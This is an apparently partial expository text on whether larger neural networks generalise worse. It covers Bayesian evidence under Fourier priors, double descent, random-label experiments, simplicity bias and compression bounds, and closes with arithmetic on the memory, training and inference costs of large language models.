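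| Scaling exponent γ | G(Δ) for small Δ is proportional to | Functions under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 1 (it does not shrink) | discontinuous |
| 2 | Δ | Brownian |
| 3 | Δ²(1 − ln Δ) | borderline smooth |
| above 3 | Δ² | smooth |

Each frequency contributes 2(1 − cos dΔ)/d^γ to G, apart from the overall scale. For waves that are slow compared with the distance, this is close to Δ² × d^(2−γ). If γ is above 3, the sum of these contributions stays finite however many frequencies the model includes, so G is proportional to Δ². If γ is exactly 3, the contributions are proportional to 1/d, and adding them up to a frequency of about 1/Δ produces the logarithm in the table. If γ is 2, each slow wave contributes about Δ², and there are about 1/Δ of them, which gives Δ. When the distance halves, G falls to about a quarter for smooth functions and to a half for Brownian ones, but doesn't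 change for discontinuous ones.

They then fixed the order at D = 200, which gives 401 parameters for 24 data points, and computed the evidence for different values of γ and of the overall scale. The evidence peaked around γ = 3, the value they had used in the earlier experiment. A small γ allows very rough functions and spreads probability over many data sets, while a large γ concentrates it on smooth functions, which fit a step poorly. The evidence was therefore again highest at an intermediate value, this time of the functions' roughness, while the number of parameters stayed the same.

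The evidence measures only how probable each prior makes these 24 noisy readings, so its peak does not identify how the data arose. The Fourier coefficients of a function with a jump shrink roughly as 1/d, and their squares as 1/d², which corresponds to γ = 2, but the evidence peaked at a smoother prior.

Rasmussen and Ghahramani concluded that the automatic razor always operates on the complexity of functions and does not necessarily penalise the number of parameters. According to Ghahramani and Seidenfeld's lecture slides, *Bayesian Model Selection* (2002), the evidence does not necessarily favour a small model when data are scarce, although people often recommend one. With very little data, the evidence is roughly equal for models of all sizes, since hardly any of them can be ruled out.

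### The consequence for small networks

This weakens the evidence as an argument for small networks. If a designer gives both digit networks the same prior standard deviation for every outgoing weight, the large network's prior gives more probability to extreme functions, which may well lower its evidence. But the designer could remove this penalty by shrinking the prior as the layer widens, without deleting any units. A hill in the evidence over network size may therefore reflect how the prior changes with size, and anyone who cites one in favour of a small network has to show that the prior was reasonable at every size.

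The result doesn't favour large networks either. In the flat part of the curve, models of order 10 and order 200 predict nearly the same values, so the additional waves bring no benefit. The first razor therefore favours the order-10 model, which has 21 coefficients to store instead of 401. Rasmussen and Ghahramani accepted that computation is sometimes a reason to avoid very large models, but they also noted that adjusting a continuous quantity such as γ may be easier than searching through separate model sizes.

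In their slides, Ghahramani and Seidenfeld favour large or infinite models in theory, but describe choosing a size as sometimes attractive in practice because it yields smaller models and permits faster approximations. An infinite model that reduces to a Gaussian process has no weights to store, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples. Going from 24 examples to MNIST's 60,000 would multiply that time by about 16 billion.

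### The order-dependent polynomial

Wilson uses the 2000 paper to support a broader recommendation. In Wilson's view, a designer should keep the model class as flexible as possible and add a preference for simple functions, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. The running example is a polynomial with terms up to a high power J, fitted by minimising

loss = misfit to the data + Σ g^j w_j²,

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and g is a number above 1. With g = 2, a coefficient of 1 costs 2 on x, 8 on x³ and 32,768 on x¹⁵. The penalty is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior whose precision grows with the power, much as Rasmussen and Ghahramani's grew with frequency.

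Suppose the data are three points on the line y = x, at x = 0, 0.5 and 1. The line fits them with a penalty of 2. The cubic 1.5x − 1.5x² + x³ also passes through all three points, but its penalty is 4.5 + 9 + 8 = 21.5. Of all the cubics through the points, the one with the lowest penalty differs from the line by less than 0.003 between x = 0 and x = 1. If further points bent away from the line, the model could still use the higher powers to fit them, but with a larger penalty.

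Wilson compared three models on three regression problems: a second-order polynomial, an ordinary 15th-order polynomial, and a 15th-order polynomial with the order-dependent penalty. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial matched or beat both others on every problem and at every training set size. Each problem had one input and a known underlying function, so the results are better evidence for the principle than for the size of the benefit elsewhere.

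Wilson also criticises the polynomial example in Christopher Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006), where the evidence is highest for a polynomial of intermediate order. Bishop gave every coefficient a prior of the same width. Wilson calls the result an artefact of that choice, and argues that with an order-dependent prior the evidence could have been highest for an arbitrarily high order.

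Bishop's general explanation depends on a similar assumption. His textbook's approximation, reproduced in Bekkers's lecture slides *Bayesian Linear Regression*, gives every parameter the same Occam factor, so the penalty on the log evidence grows in proportion to the number of parameters. An order-dependent prior breaks this assumption because the coefficients it already holds near zero have Occam factors close to 1.

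Wilson overstates Rasmussen and Ghahramani's result in writing that the evidence "favours" higher-order Fourier models under such a prior. Their graph is flat above a certain order, which means that larger models are neither penalised nor favoured.

A physics example shows the same dependence on the prior with only one additional parameter. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, compares two laws for the height of a falling object. One has linear and quadratic terms in time, and the other adds a cubic term, which makes the acceleration change over time. With a wide prior on the cubic coefficient (a standard deviation of 50 m/s³), four measurements favour the simpler law by about 120 to 1. Most of this comes from the third measurement, because the simpler law predicts it sharply from the first two and the cubic law does not.

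If the prior instead restricts the cubic coefficient to values far below 1 m/s³, the evidence favours neither law. Fowlie points out that someone who suspects that gravity changes slightly over time would expect a tiny coefficient, while someone who drops a sheet of paper that flutters would expect a large one. The right width for the prior therefore depends on facts about falling objects and cannot be found by counting the terms in the formula.

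### How far the result reaches

With γ = 3, the prior over functions converges as D grows, so the evidence and the predictions must level off for any data set of fixed size. However, the positions of the hill at D = 6 and the peak at γ = 3 come from Rasmussen and Ghahramani's single set of 24 points with one input. The best exponent might be different for another data set, and the earlier warnings about choosing a prior by its evidence apply here too.

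A larger difference is that a Fourier model's waves are fixed in advance and only their coefficients change, while a neural network also learns its features, the patterns to which its hidden units respond. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, tested a case where this matters, using small two-layer networks without the cut-off at zero. The data had 20 inputs of four numbers each, and random networks with 1, 2 or 4 hidden units produced the target outputs. The prior on the outgoing weights shrank with width, as Neal recommends. Aitchison estimated the evidence at many widths by averaging over 64,000 draws from the prior.

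Aitchison found that the evidence and the predictions for new data were both best when a network's width matched that of the network that generated the data. There was also a best width when none of the candidate models was correct. To test this case, Aitchison generated the targets from altered inputs, either multiplied by 100 or with all but one set to zero, and gave the candidate networks the original inputs. The evidence can therefore still peak at a particular width when the prior is scaled with width.

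The wide networks lost because they were too rigid, whereas the usual explanation is that large networks are too flexible. The first-layer weights determine the kernel, and in a narrow network different weights give very different kernels, so inference can favour those that fit the data. Each diagonal entry of the matrix that carries this variation is an average of squared random weights, one for each hidden unit. The standard deviation of an entry is about 71 per cent of its mean with 4 units, and about 4.5 per cent with 1,000. In the infinite limit the entry does not vary, and the network reduces to ordinary Bayesian linear regression. The wide networks were therefore less flexible than the narrow ones, despite having more parameters.

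*Beyond NNGP* (2026) describes the same loss in general terms. In the standard infinite-width limit, feature learning disappears and Bayesian inference becomes regression with a kernel fixed in advance. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a different limit, in which feature learning survives. There the prior scales the network's output towards zero as the width grows, so the features have to adapt strongly to fit the labels. Neal had also proposed priors under which a few hidden units keep large outgoing weights however wide the layer becomes, so single units can still represent features found in the data.

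*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) reports the exact evidence for deep networks without the cut-off at zero. Under one choice of prior, very wide networks have exponentially more evidence if their number of layers grows in proportion to their width than if it stays fixed. There is still a best ratio of depth to width, so the evidence does not favour unlimited depth at a given width.

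Rasmussen and Ghahramani also averaged exactly over the coefficients, while designers usually train a network to one setting of its weights. Accurate averaging takes a lot of computation for networks. In the 2022 talk, Neal reported that a run on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with a network of 239,370 parameters took 11 days on one graphics processor. The difference between the two methods may matter less than it seems, since *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* reports that averaging over settings that fit the training data closely typically generalises about as well as ordinary training. That comparison is of predictive accuracy, and does not establish that training favours the same simple functions as the γ = 3 prior.

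## Why do networks with more parameters than data often generalise well?

A network trained to a single setting of its weights often makes no errors on the training data. If it has far more parameters than examples, the classical view predicts that it will do badly on new data, but it often does well. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2016, many of which appeal to some form of Occam's razor.

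### Networks that learn random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained the same image classifiers, with the same settings, on true and random labels. For the random labels, they replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with one of the ten classes drawn at random, so nothing in the training data could help with new images. The table gives the results of training without any of the usual precautions against overfitting. Inception and AlexNet, here in small versions, are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The other two are fully connected, like the digit networks.

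| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With the true labels, all four networks classified every training image correctly. They learned the random labels almost as well, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

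These results rule out any explanation that relies only on the capacity of the model class. A capacity bound depends on the class and the number of examples, and randomising the labels changes neither. Inception's generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points on the true labels and 90 on the random ones. A bound that covers both cases has to allow a gap of at least 90 points, which makes it too loose to be useful for the true labels.

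Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random-label experiment counts against the idea that training reaches only a small part of the model class, making the class simple in effect. If training could reach only a simple set of functions, none of them would fit random labels, and the training error would be high too, not just the error on new images.

The usual precautions do not explain the result either. Weight decay penalises large weights, and data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the images, such as random crops. Inception classified 89.05 per cent of the test images correctly with both, and still classified 85.75 per cent correctly without them.

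The table also shows that parameter count can be a poor guide to test accuracy. Inception and the network with three hidden layers have nearly the same number of parameters and the same perfect training accuracy on the true labels, so the second razor gives a designer almost no reason to prefer either, yet their test accuracies differ by 33 points.

### The second descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the U-shaped curve to models large enough to fit the training data exactly. As models grew, test error followed the classical curve, falling and then rising to a peak at the interpolation threshold, the size at which an exact fit first becomes possible. Beyond this threshold, the error fell again, often below the lowest point of the U. They called this shape double descent.

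One of their experiments trained networks of the same design as the digit networks, with a single hidden layer, on 4,000 MNIST images. A network has to match ten output values for each image, so they expected the threshold at 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, and found it there. By the same rule, the threshold for all 60,000 images is 600,000 parameters, or about 755 hidden units. Both digit networks have more parameters than examples, but the small one, with 79,510 parameters, is below this threshold and the large one, with 795,010, is above it.

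Double descent was strongest in a simpler model whose first-layer weights stay random, so training adjusts only the outgoing weights. Trained on 10,000 images, this model was no better than guessing with 10,000 random features, but with more features it became more accurate than the best smaller model. Belkin and colleagues also saw double descent in ensembles of decision trees. They added that the classical U-shaped curve better describes many ImageNet networks, which are too small to reach the threshold of about a billion parameters (a million images times a thousand classes).

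Double descent was observed before it was named, and Wilson traces it to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989. Nakkiran and colleagues demonstrated it in modern deep networks in 2019. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes a setting in which it shows up clearly, with 18-layer image networks trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes through the data and 15 per cent of the labels deliberately made wrong. The second descent can appear as the networks get wider and as training continues.

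Nakkiran and colleagues also found that more training data can make a network worse. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) analyses this effect in a simpler model. More data moves the threshold to a larger network size. By Belkin's rule, the threshold for 8,000 images is 80,000 parameters, almost exactly the size of the small digit network, which is well past the threshold for 4,000 images. Doubling the data from 4,000 to 8,000 images could therefore raise its test error.

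However, a designer may never encounter the peak. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), the effect is most prominent when labels are wrong and weaker when training stops early. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and image transformers improve with size, and suggests that early stopping and similar practices may be the reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the second descent does not mean a larger model always generalises better.

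### Ten thousand times the parameters

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared 2,160 fully connected networks that all classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. The second razor applies here because the networks had equal training errors. Very few of the large networks overfitted. The network with the best test accuracy had the most parameters, about 10,000 times as many as the smallest network that could fit the data.

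Novak and colleagues then looked for a measure of complexity that would predict the generalisation gap. The best they found was sensitivity, or how much the network's class probabilities change when the pixels change slightly. They computed it as the Jacobian norm, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes of every class probability with respect to every pixel. If the norm at some image is 3, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each pixel typically moves the probabilities by about 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 in total.

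Novak and colleagues found that networks less sensitive to changes in their input had smaller generalisation gaps on all four image datasets they tested. Training on random labels raised both the sensitivity and the gap, and data augmentation lowered both. The number of times a network crosses from one linear region to another was a worse predictor of the gap, because networks with more units have more crossings whether or not they generalise. Novak and colleagues noted that Rasmussen and Ghahramani had already measured complexity by how much a function's output varies, though on a toy problem.

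The experiment used only fully connected networks and image classification tasks, where a small change in the pixels rarely changes the right answer. Novak and colleagues warned that sensitivity might be a poor guide in a field such as weather forecasting, where small differences can matter a great deal. Still, the experiment shows that, within one large family of networks with equal training error, choosing the smallest would have been a poor way to get high accuracy.

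### Does the curve fold back into a U?

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined Belkin's experiments with trees, boosting and linear regression. They argued that the horizontal axis of Belkin's graphs mixes two different ways of adding parameters.

Belkin and colleagues measured the size of their tree models by the total number of leaves. A single tree cannot have more leaves than there are training examples, so when the tree could grow no further, they added more trees and averaged their predictions. Curth and colleagues varied tree size and the number of trees separately. They found that test error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as a fixed number of trees grew larger, but only fell as they added more trees of a fixed size. The second descent in test error began exactly where Belkin and colleagues had switched from growing a tree to adding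 trees. By switching earlier or later, Curth and colleagues could move the peak in test error or remove it.

In linear regression, the switch is implicit in the calculation. When there are more features than examples, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest sum of squares. Curth and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to condensing all the features into as many new ones as there are examples, then fitting one coefficient to each new feature. With 10,000 examples and 50,000 features, the method therefore fits only 10,000 coefficients. The extra features help it build better condensed features.

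They then replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. All these methods predict by taking a weighted combination of the training labels. To get the effective number, they add up the squares of the weights for each new input, average these sums over the new inputs and multiply by the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, a tree that copies the label of one training example has a single weight of 1, so its effective number is 10,000. If a forest averages this tree with a second one that copies a different example, the weights are ½ and ½ and their squares add up to ½. The effective number falls to 5,000, even though the forest has twice as many leaves as the tree.

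Plotted against this measure, all three curves took the traditional U shape again. This supports the classical idea that there is a best level of complexity, but not the practice of judging complexity by model size. In each method, adding parameters in the second way reduced the effective number of parameters, and performance improved or at least did not worsen.

Curth and colleagues deliberately excluded deep networks, so their result does not explain the experiments of Nakkiran or Novak. A follow-up, *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), applied the measure to neural networks on CIFAR-10. As the networks grew past the interpolation threshold, the effective number of parameters fell on new images but kept rising on the training images. This extends the argument to at least some deep networks. But the measure requires a trained network, so a designer cannot use it to choose a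 network's size before training.

Researchers disagree about which measure of complexity explains why these networks generalise. Wilson, like Maddox and colleagues, uses effective dimension, which counts the directions in which the data determine the parameters, and reports that it tracks the second descent in linear models and deep networks. Curth and colleagues object that in linear regression it does not fall once there are more parameters than examples. The constant α in its formula may account for part of the disagreement. If α is close to zero, every non-zero eigenvalue contributes almost 1, so the total stays near the number of examples as features are added. With a larger α, the total can fall.

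### Simplicity bias with two weights

A large model class contains many functions that fit the training data equally well, but most of them predict poorly on new data. Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning method to choose the simple ones. A model with two weights is enough to show how this bias can arise without anyone designing it.

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has inputs (1, 1) and target 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it exactly, for example (1, 1), (2, 0) or (3, −1). These models make different predictions for other inputs, such as 2, 4 and 6 for the input (2, 0).

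Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss. With the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², the slope is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 2) for both weights, so both always change by the same amount. Starting from (0, 0), where the slope is −4, a step size of 0.1 moves the weights to (0.4, 0.4), then (0.64, 0.64), then (0.784, 0.784), and they settle at (1, 1). The squares of these final weights add up to 2, the smallest total of any pair that fits, compared with 4 for (2, 0) and 10 for (3, −1).

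The loss contains no penalty on large weights. The preference comes from the starting point and from each step moving both weights equally. If training starts at (1, −1), it ends at (2, 0). Zhang and colleagues showed more generally that, for linear models with at least as many features as examples, gradient descent started at zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among all that fit the data exactly.

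The same preference explains the peak at the interpolation threshold. Suppose the model has one feature, with the value 0.1, and one example with target 2. The number of parameters equals the number of examples, and the only weight that fits is 20. A change of 1 in the feature then moves the prediction by 20, and any noise in the target changes the weight by ten times as much. Now add a second feature, with the value 1. The smallest weights that fit are about 0.2 and 1.98, and a change of 1 in the first feature moves the prediction by only 0.2. With more features, more sets of weights fit the example, and some of them are much smaller.

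When Belkin and colleagues fitted 10 data points with 40 random features, the length of the weight vector, adjusted for the number of features, was about 695. With 4,000 features it was about 159, and the fitted curve looked smoother. They described choosing the smoothest function that fits the data as a form of Occam's razor. On this account, enlarging the model class can make the learned function simpler.

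Mathematicians can calculate the whole double-descent curve for linear models and a few related ones. A complete theory for deep networks "remains elusive", according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

### Simplicity bias in deep networks

The best evidence that simplicity bias makes deep networks generalise would come from changing only that bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using a problem small enough to analyse closely. Their networks learned rules that give a yes-or-no answer for each combination of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2^7 = 128 combinations and therefore 2^128 possible rules. The networks trained on 64 combinations until they made no errors and were then tested on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 rules agree with any 64 training answers, and a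 learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test.

To measure the complexity of a rule, they wrote its 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and estimated how far a standard compression method could shorten it. They then drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded the rule each network produced. Simple rules were far more common than complicated ones. In networks with tanh hidden units, which have an S-shaped response, increasing the spread of the initial weights from 1 to 8 weakened this preference, even though the architecture and number of parameters stayed the same.

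The networks with the weaker bias made significantly more errors on new inputs when the true rule was simple. When the rule was very complicated, both kinds of network did badly. This is good evidence that the bias itself matters and that its benefit depends on the problem.

Even the weakened networks favoured the simplest rules by a factor of about 10^25 over the average rule, but this was not enough, because the number of rules grows exponentially with complexity. Roughly a thousand rules take 10 bits to describe, and a million take 20 bits. A learner that gives each 10-bit rule a probability of about one in a thousand and each 20-bit rule about one in a million therefore gives the two groups about the same total probability. In the networks with the normal spread, the probability of a rule fell about this fast with complexity, which cancelled the growth in the number of rules. In the weakened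 networks it fell more slowly, so complicated rules had more total probability than simple ones.

Mingard and colleagues also discarded every learned rule above a certain complexity, which imitates the classical method of limiting the model class. For the random learner, errors increased steadily as they raised the limit beyond the complexity of the true rule. For the strongly biased network, the limit hardly mattered once it was high enough to include the true rule, so a learner with a strong enough bias towards simple rules does not need a small model class.

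Seven-input rules are very different from photographs or text. For larger systems, Wilson cites his 2024 work with Micah Goldblum and colleagues, which found that neural networks, especially large transformers (the design behind current language models), are biased towards functions with short descriptions. Larger language models also generated simpler sequences than smaller ones.

### Do larger networks compress to smaller files?

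Wilson argues that none of this behaviour is peculiar to deep learning or especially mysterious. A Gaussian process, which has no trained features, also fits the wrong labels perfectly in Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiment with partly random labels and still generalises reasonably. A linear model also shows double descent. In Wilson's view, these models share a soft inductive bias, which means a flexible model class with a preference for simple functions.

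Wilson gives two reasons why more parameters help. The first is that they make a network more flexible. The second is the surprising claim that, after training, a network with more parameters can be stored in less memory than one with fewer. The larger of the two digit networks starts out ten times the size of the smaller, so its compression ratio would have to be more than ten times as high for this to hold.

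The evidence for this claim varies in strength. Maddox and colleagues found that effective dimension falls as networks get wider, which suggests that the data determine fewer of the parameters in wider networks, and a loosely determined parameter takes fewer digits to store. But effective dimension is not a file size, and it changes when the parameters are rescaled. The finding about language models concerns the sequences they produce, not their weights. The most direct evidence comes from the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, where larger networks in the second descent had similar training errors and compressed to smaller sizes. However, those networks were trained with a special procedure meant to make them compressible, so the result shows that a compact large network can exist but not that an ordinarily trained one will have a smaller file.

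Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks have this stronger preference, and offers a partial answer based on volume. Some parameter settings are flat, meaning that the parameters can change noticeably without raising the loss. As a network grows, flat settings make up a growing share of all the settings that fit the data, so training is more likely to end up at one. Flat settings also tend to be compressible, because their parameters need little precision.

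If this is right, the training method should matter less than many researchers assumed. Wilson cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2022), who drew random weights until they fit the data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained in the usual way. But Novak and colleagues found smaller generalisation gaps when networks trained on small batches of images than on all the images at once. Wilson concludes that the training method improves generalisation but isn't its main cause, which is consistent with both findings.

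### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn accept that such preferences exist but deny that calling them preferences for simplicity explains anything. Their August 2026 objection starts from the classical guarantee for low-capacity model classes, which holds for any data source and so does not assume that the world is simple.

The newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the individual function that training selects. Sterkenburg and colleagues break them down into three steps. Researchers first identify a preference among the functions that fit the data perfectly, such as a preference for small weights. They then interpret it as a preference for simplicity, and finally assume that simpler functions do better on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that supports the last step for individual functions. They argue that calling the preference "simplicity"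 obscures this gap, because it makes a substantial assumption about the data look like the familiar principle of Occam's razor.

The two-weight example shows why the choice of measure is an assumption. If someone records the second input in units ten times smaller, the example becomes (1, 10) and the target stays 2. The smallest weights that fit are now about 0.02 and 0.198, which are 0.02 and 1.98 in the old units. The model now relies almost entirely on the second input instead of on both equally, and for an input of (2, 0) in the old units it predicts about 0.04 instead of 2. Each solution has the smallest sum of squared weights in its own units, so an explanation of why gradient descent generalises must also cover why small weights are good in the units that people happen to use.

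Wilson's compression bounds seem to provide the missing theorem, because they apply to a single trained network. They also meet Zhang and colleagues' requirement that a useful measure distinguish networks trained on real labels from networks trained on random ones. Wilson cites Dziugaite and Roy (2017), whose related bound was informative for networks trained on true MNIST labels but not for those trained on random labels. Capacity does not meet the requirement, because it is the same in both cases.

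Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that these bounds depend on a prior, and are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under it. Whether they are compressible depends on the problem. Lotfi and colleagues themselves attributed their tight bounds to the large amount of structure in real data sets, which is the kind of assumption the objection is about.

Each side is right about a different question. The bound guarantees the performance of a trained network with a small file and low training error, without any assumption about how simple the world is. But it cannot explain why such a small file fitted the data, or why one should expect the same of the next data set.

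Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap but endorse none. They find the assumption that the world is simple too sweeping to explain much. A more modest idea is that people collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. Another option is to accept explanations that hold in only one field. Batterman and Woodward (2025), for example, argue that deep networks do well on photographs because natural images have particular statistical regularities that such networks are good at finding. Such an explanation may not apply to other data and need not involve simplicity.

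### When the simple function is the wrong one

If simplicity bias is an assumption about the data, it should fail on some problems. A well-known example is a classifier trained to tell water birds from land birds. Most water birds in the training photographs have water behind them, and the background is easier to recognise than the bird, so a network with a simplicity bias may learn the background and misclassify a duck on a lawn. The error appears only on photographs from elsewhere, because the backgrounds in held-out photographs from the same source follow the same pattern as those in the training set.

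Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, proposed a way to predict which feature a network will learn. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus the bits needed to correct the rule's predictions on each example. The first number is fixed, while the second grows with the number of examples. The table gives an example with invented bit counts, for networks that could rely on a digit's colour, its shape, or its shape together with a hidden watermark.

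| Rule | Bits for the rule | Extra bits per example | Total, 1,000 examples | Total, 10,000 examples | Total, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| Shape | 1,000 | 0.2 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 21,000 |
| Shape and watermark | 5,000 | 0.1 | 5,100 | 6,000 | 15,000 |

The shortest description uses colour with 1,000 examples, shape with 10,000 and the watermark with 100,000. If only shape reliably indicates the right answer outside the training data, the network is most reliable with an intermediate amount of data. With too little, simplicity bias leads it to use colour as a shortcut. As the amount of data grows, the same bias at first keeps it from using the watermark, which is more predictive in training but useless elsewhere.

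Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured and watermarked MNIST digits, where the task was to decide whether a digit was below or above 5. They estimated each rule's complexity from how many examples a network needed to learn it. The predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with those of trained networks across all settings. The theory predicts sudden switches because it assumes that each rule uses separate features, but the networks changed gradually, and Marty and colleagues acknowledge that features overlap in realistic data. Their experiments support the mechanism but do not show how often it determines what large networks learn.

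Tables of data, such as patient records or bank accounts, may be another weak spot. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues, who argued in 2024 and 2025 that simplicity bias is not universally useful. Teney and colleagues trace the bias to the hidden units' cut-off at zero, and find that networks with such units are close to optimal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, including learning from tables. Goldblum and colleagues proved that even networks designed for images have a bias that helps with tables. Both claims can be true, since a bias can help with a task without being the best one for it.

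### Parsimony as a proxy

In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Dubova and colleagues reassessed parsimony across science, drawing partly on the success of over-parameterised models. They also noted that scientific models are usually wrong in some respect, and that researchers now have better tools for handling complex ones. They argued that parsimony is only a proxy for the benefits people expect from it, and that its usefulness depends on which benefit they need. They concluded that progress sometimes requires complex models, as in predicting how proteins fold or forecasting the climate, and that simple and complex models can complement each other.

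A neural network's parameter count is a poor proxy for its accuracy but a much better one for its memory use.

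## What does an over-large network cost to train, store and run?

An over-large network has more parameters than it needs to reach the desired accuracy. The surplus parameters take computation to train, memory to store, and time and energy each time the network runs. Simple arithmetic on the parameter count gives a first estimate of each.

### Training

To process one token, a transformer language model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations per parameter. Working out how each weight should change takes about four more. Training therefore needs roughly

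6 × parameters × training tokens

operations, an estimate that goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens needs about 5.9 × 10^21 operations. One accelerator (a chip built for this kind of arithmetic) that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take 170 days. Doubling the parameters doubles the time.

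The same rule applies to the digit networks, with images in place of tokens. One pass through the 60,000 MNIST images takes about 29 billion operations for the small network and 286 billion for the large one. At 100 billion operations a second, the passes take about 0.3 and 3 seconds.

Training also needs memory. Most designers use Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each parameter using running averages of its recent slopes and of their squares. In plain 32-bit training, the program keeps four 4-byte numbers for every parameter: the weight, its current slope (the gradient) and the two averages. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB for these numbers. The program must also store each layer's outputs, called activations, to calculate the slopes.

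### Storage

After training, only the weights need to be stored. Each takes 4 bytes at 32-bit precision, and quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer bits, shrinks the file in proportion.

| Network | Training with Adam | 32 bits | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit network | 1.3 MB | 318 kB | 159 kB | 80 kB | 40 kB |
| Large digit network | 12.7 MB | 3.2 MB | 1.6 MB | 795 kB | 398 kB |
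| 7 billion parameters | 112 GB | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 70 billion parameters | 1,120 GB | 280 GB | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |

The large digit network takes ten times as much space as the small one in every column, but this matters only if the available memory can hold the small one but not the large one. Any laptop can hold both. A controller chip with 512 kB of storage can store the small network at 32 bits, but the large one only at 4 bits.

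Language models run into the same limits on much bigger machines. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 models on hardware ranging from a desktop graphics card with 32 GB of memory to a server with eight 80 GB H100 accelerators. A model with 70 billion parameters is too large for a single H100 at 16 bits per parameter. At 8 bits it fits and leaves 10 GB free. Part of that goes to the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

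The limit is much lower on small devices. Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, ran four language models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a computer board with 8 GB of memory, as much as many phones have. Each model took up about twice as much memory as its file size, because the software made a second copy of the weights. A model with 6.9 billion parameters, stored at about 4 bits each in a 4.2 GB file, filled the memory and finished running only because the operating system compressed some of the contents. Seven billion parameters is therefore about the most this board can run with that software, even with heavily rounded weights.

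### Speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor must read every weight the model uses. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits has 14 GB of weights. If the memory delivers 100 GB a second, reading them once takes 0.14 seconds, so the model can write at most about 7 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. At 4 bits the limit is about 29 tokens a second. A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits would write fewer than 3 tokens a second.

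If this account is right, speed multiplied by file size should be about the same for different models on the same machine. Alfarizy and colleagues did not report this product, but it can be calculated from their measurements. The table covers their three dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, on an Apple laptop and the Jetson board.

| Model | File size | Laptop, tokens per second | Laptop, speed × file size | Board, tokens per second | Board, speed × file size |
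|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.81 GB | 127.4 | 103 GB/s | 33.4 | 27 GB/s |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.99 GB | 88.0 | 87 GB/s | 24.6 | 24 GB/s |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.71 GB | 59.9 | 102 GB/s | 15.4 | 26 GB/s |

On each machine, file size multiplied by speed varies by less than a fifth, although the largest file is twice the size of the smallest. Speed is therefore roughly inversely proportional to size for a single user running a dense model.

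Companies that serve many people at once can process requests in batches, so that reading the weights once produces a token for every request in the batch. With 32 requests, the 14 GB model still gives each user at most 7 tokens a second, but the machine can produce 224 in total if its processor keeps up. The users' key-value caches limit this gain. Batching generally saves energy too. According to Yang and Armour, batch size can change the energy per token several-fold.

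### Stored and active parameters

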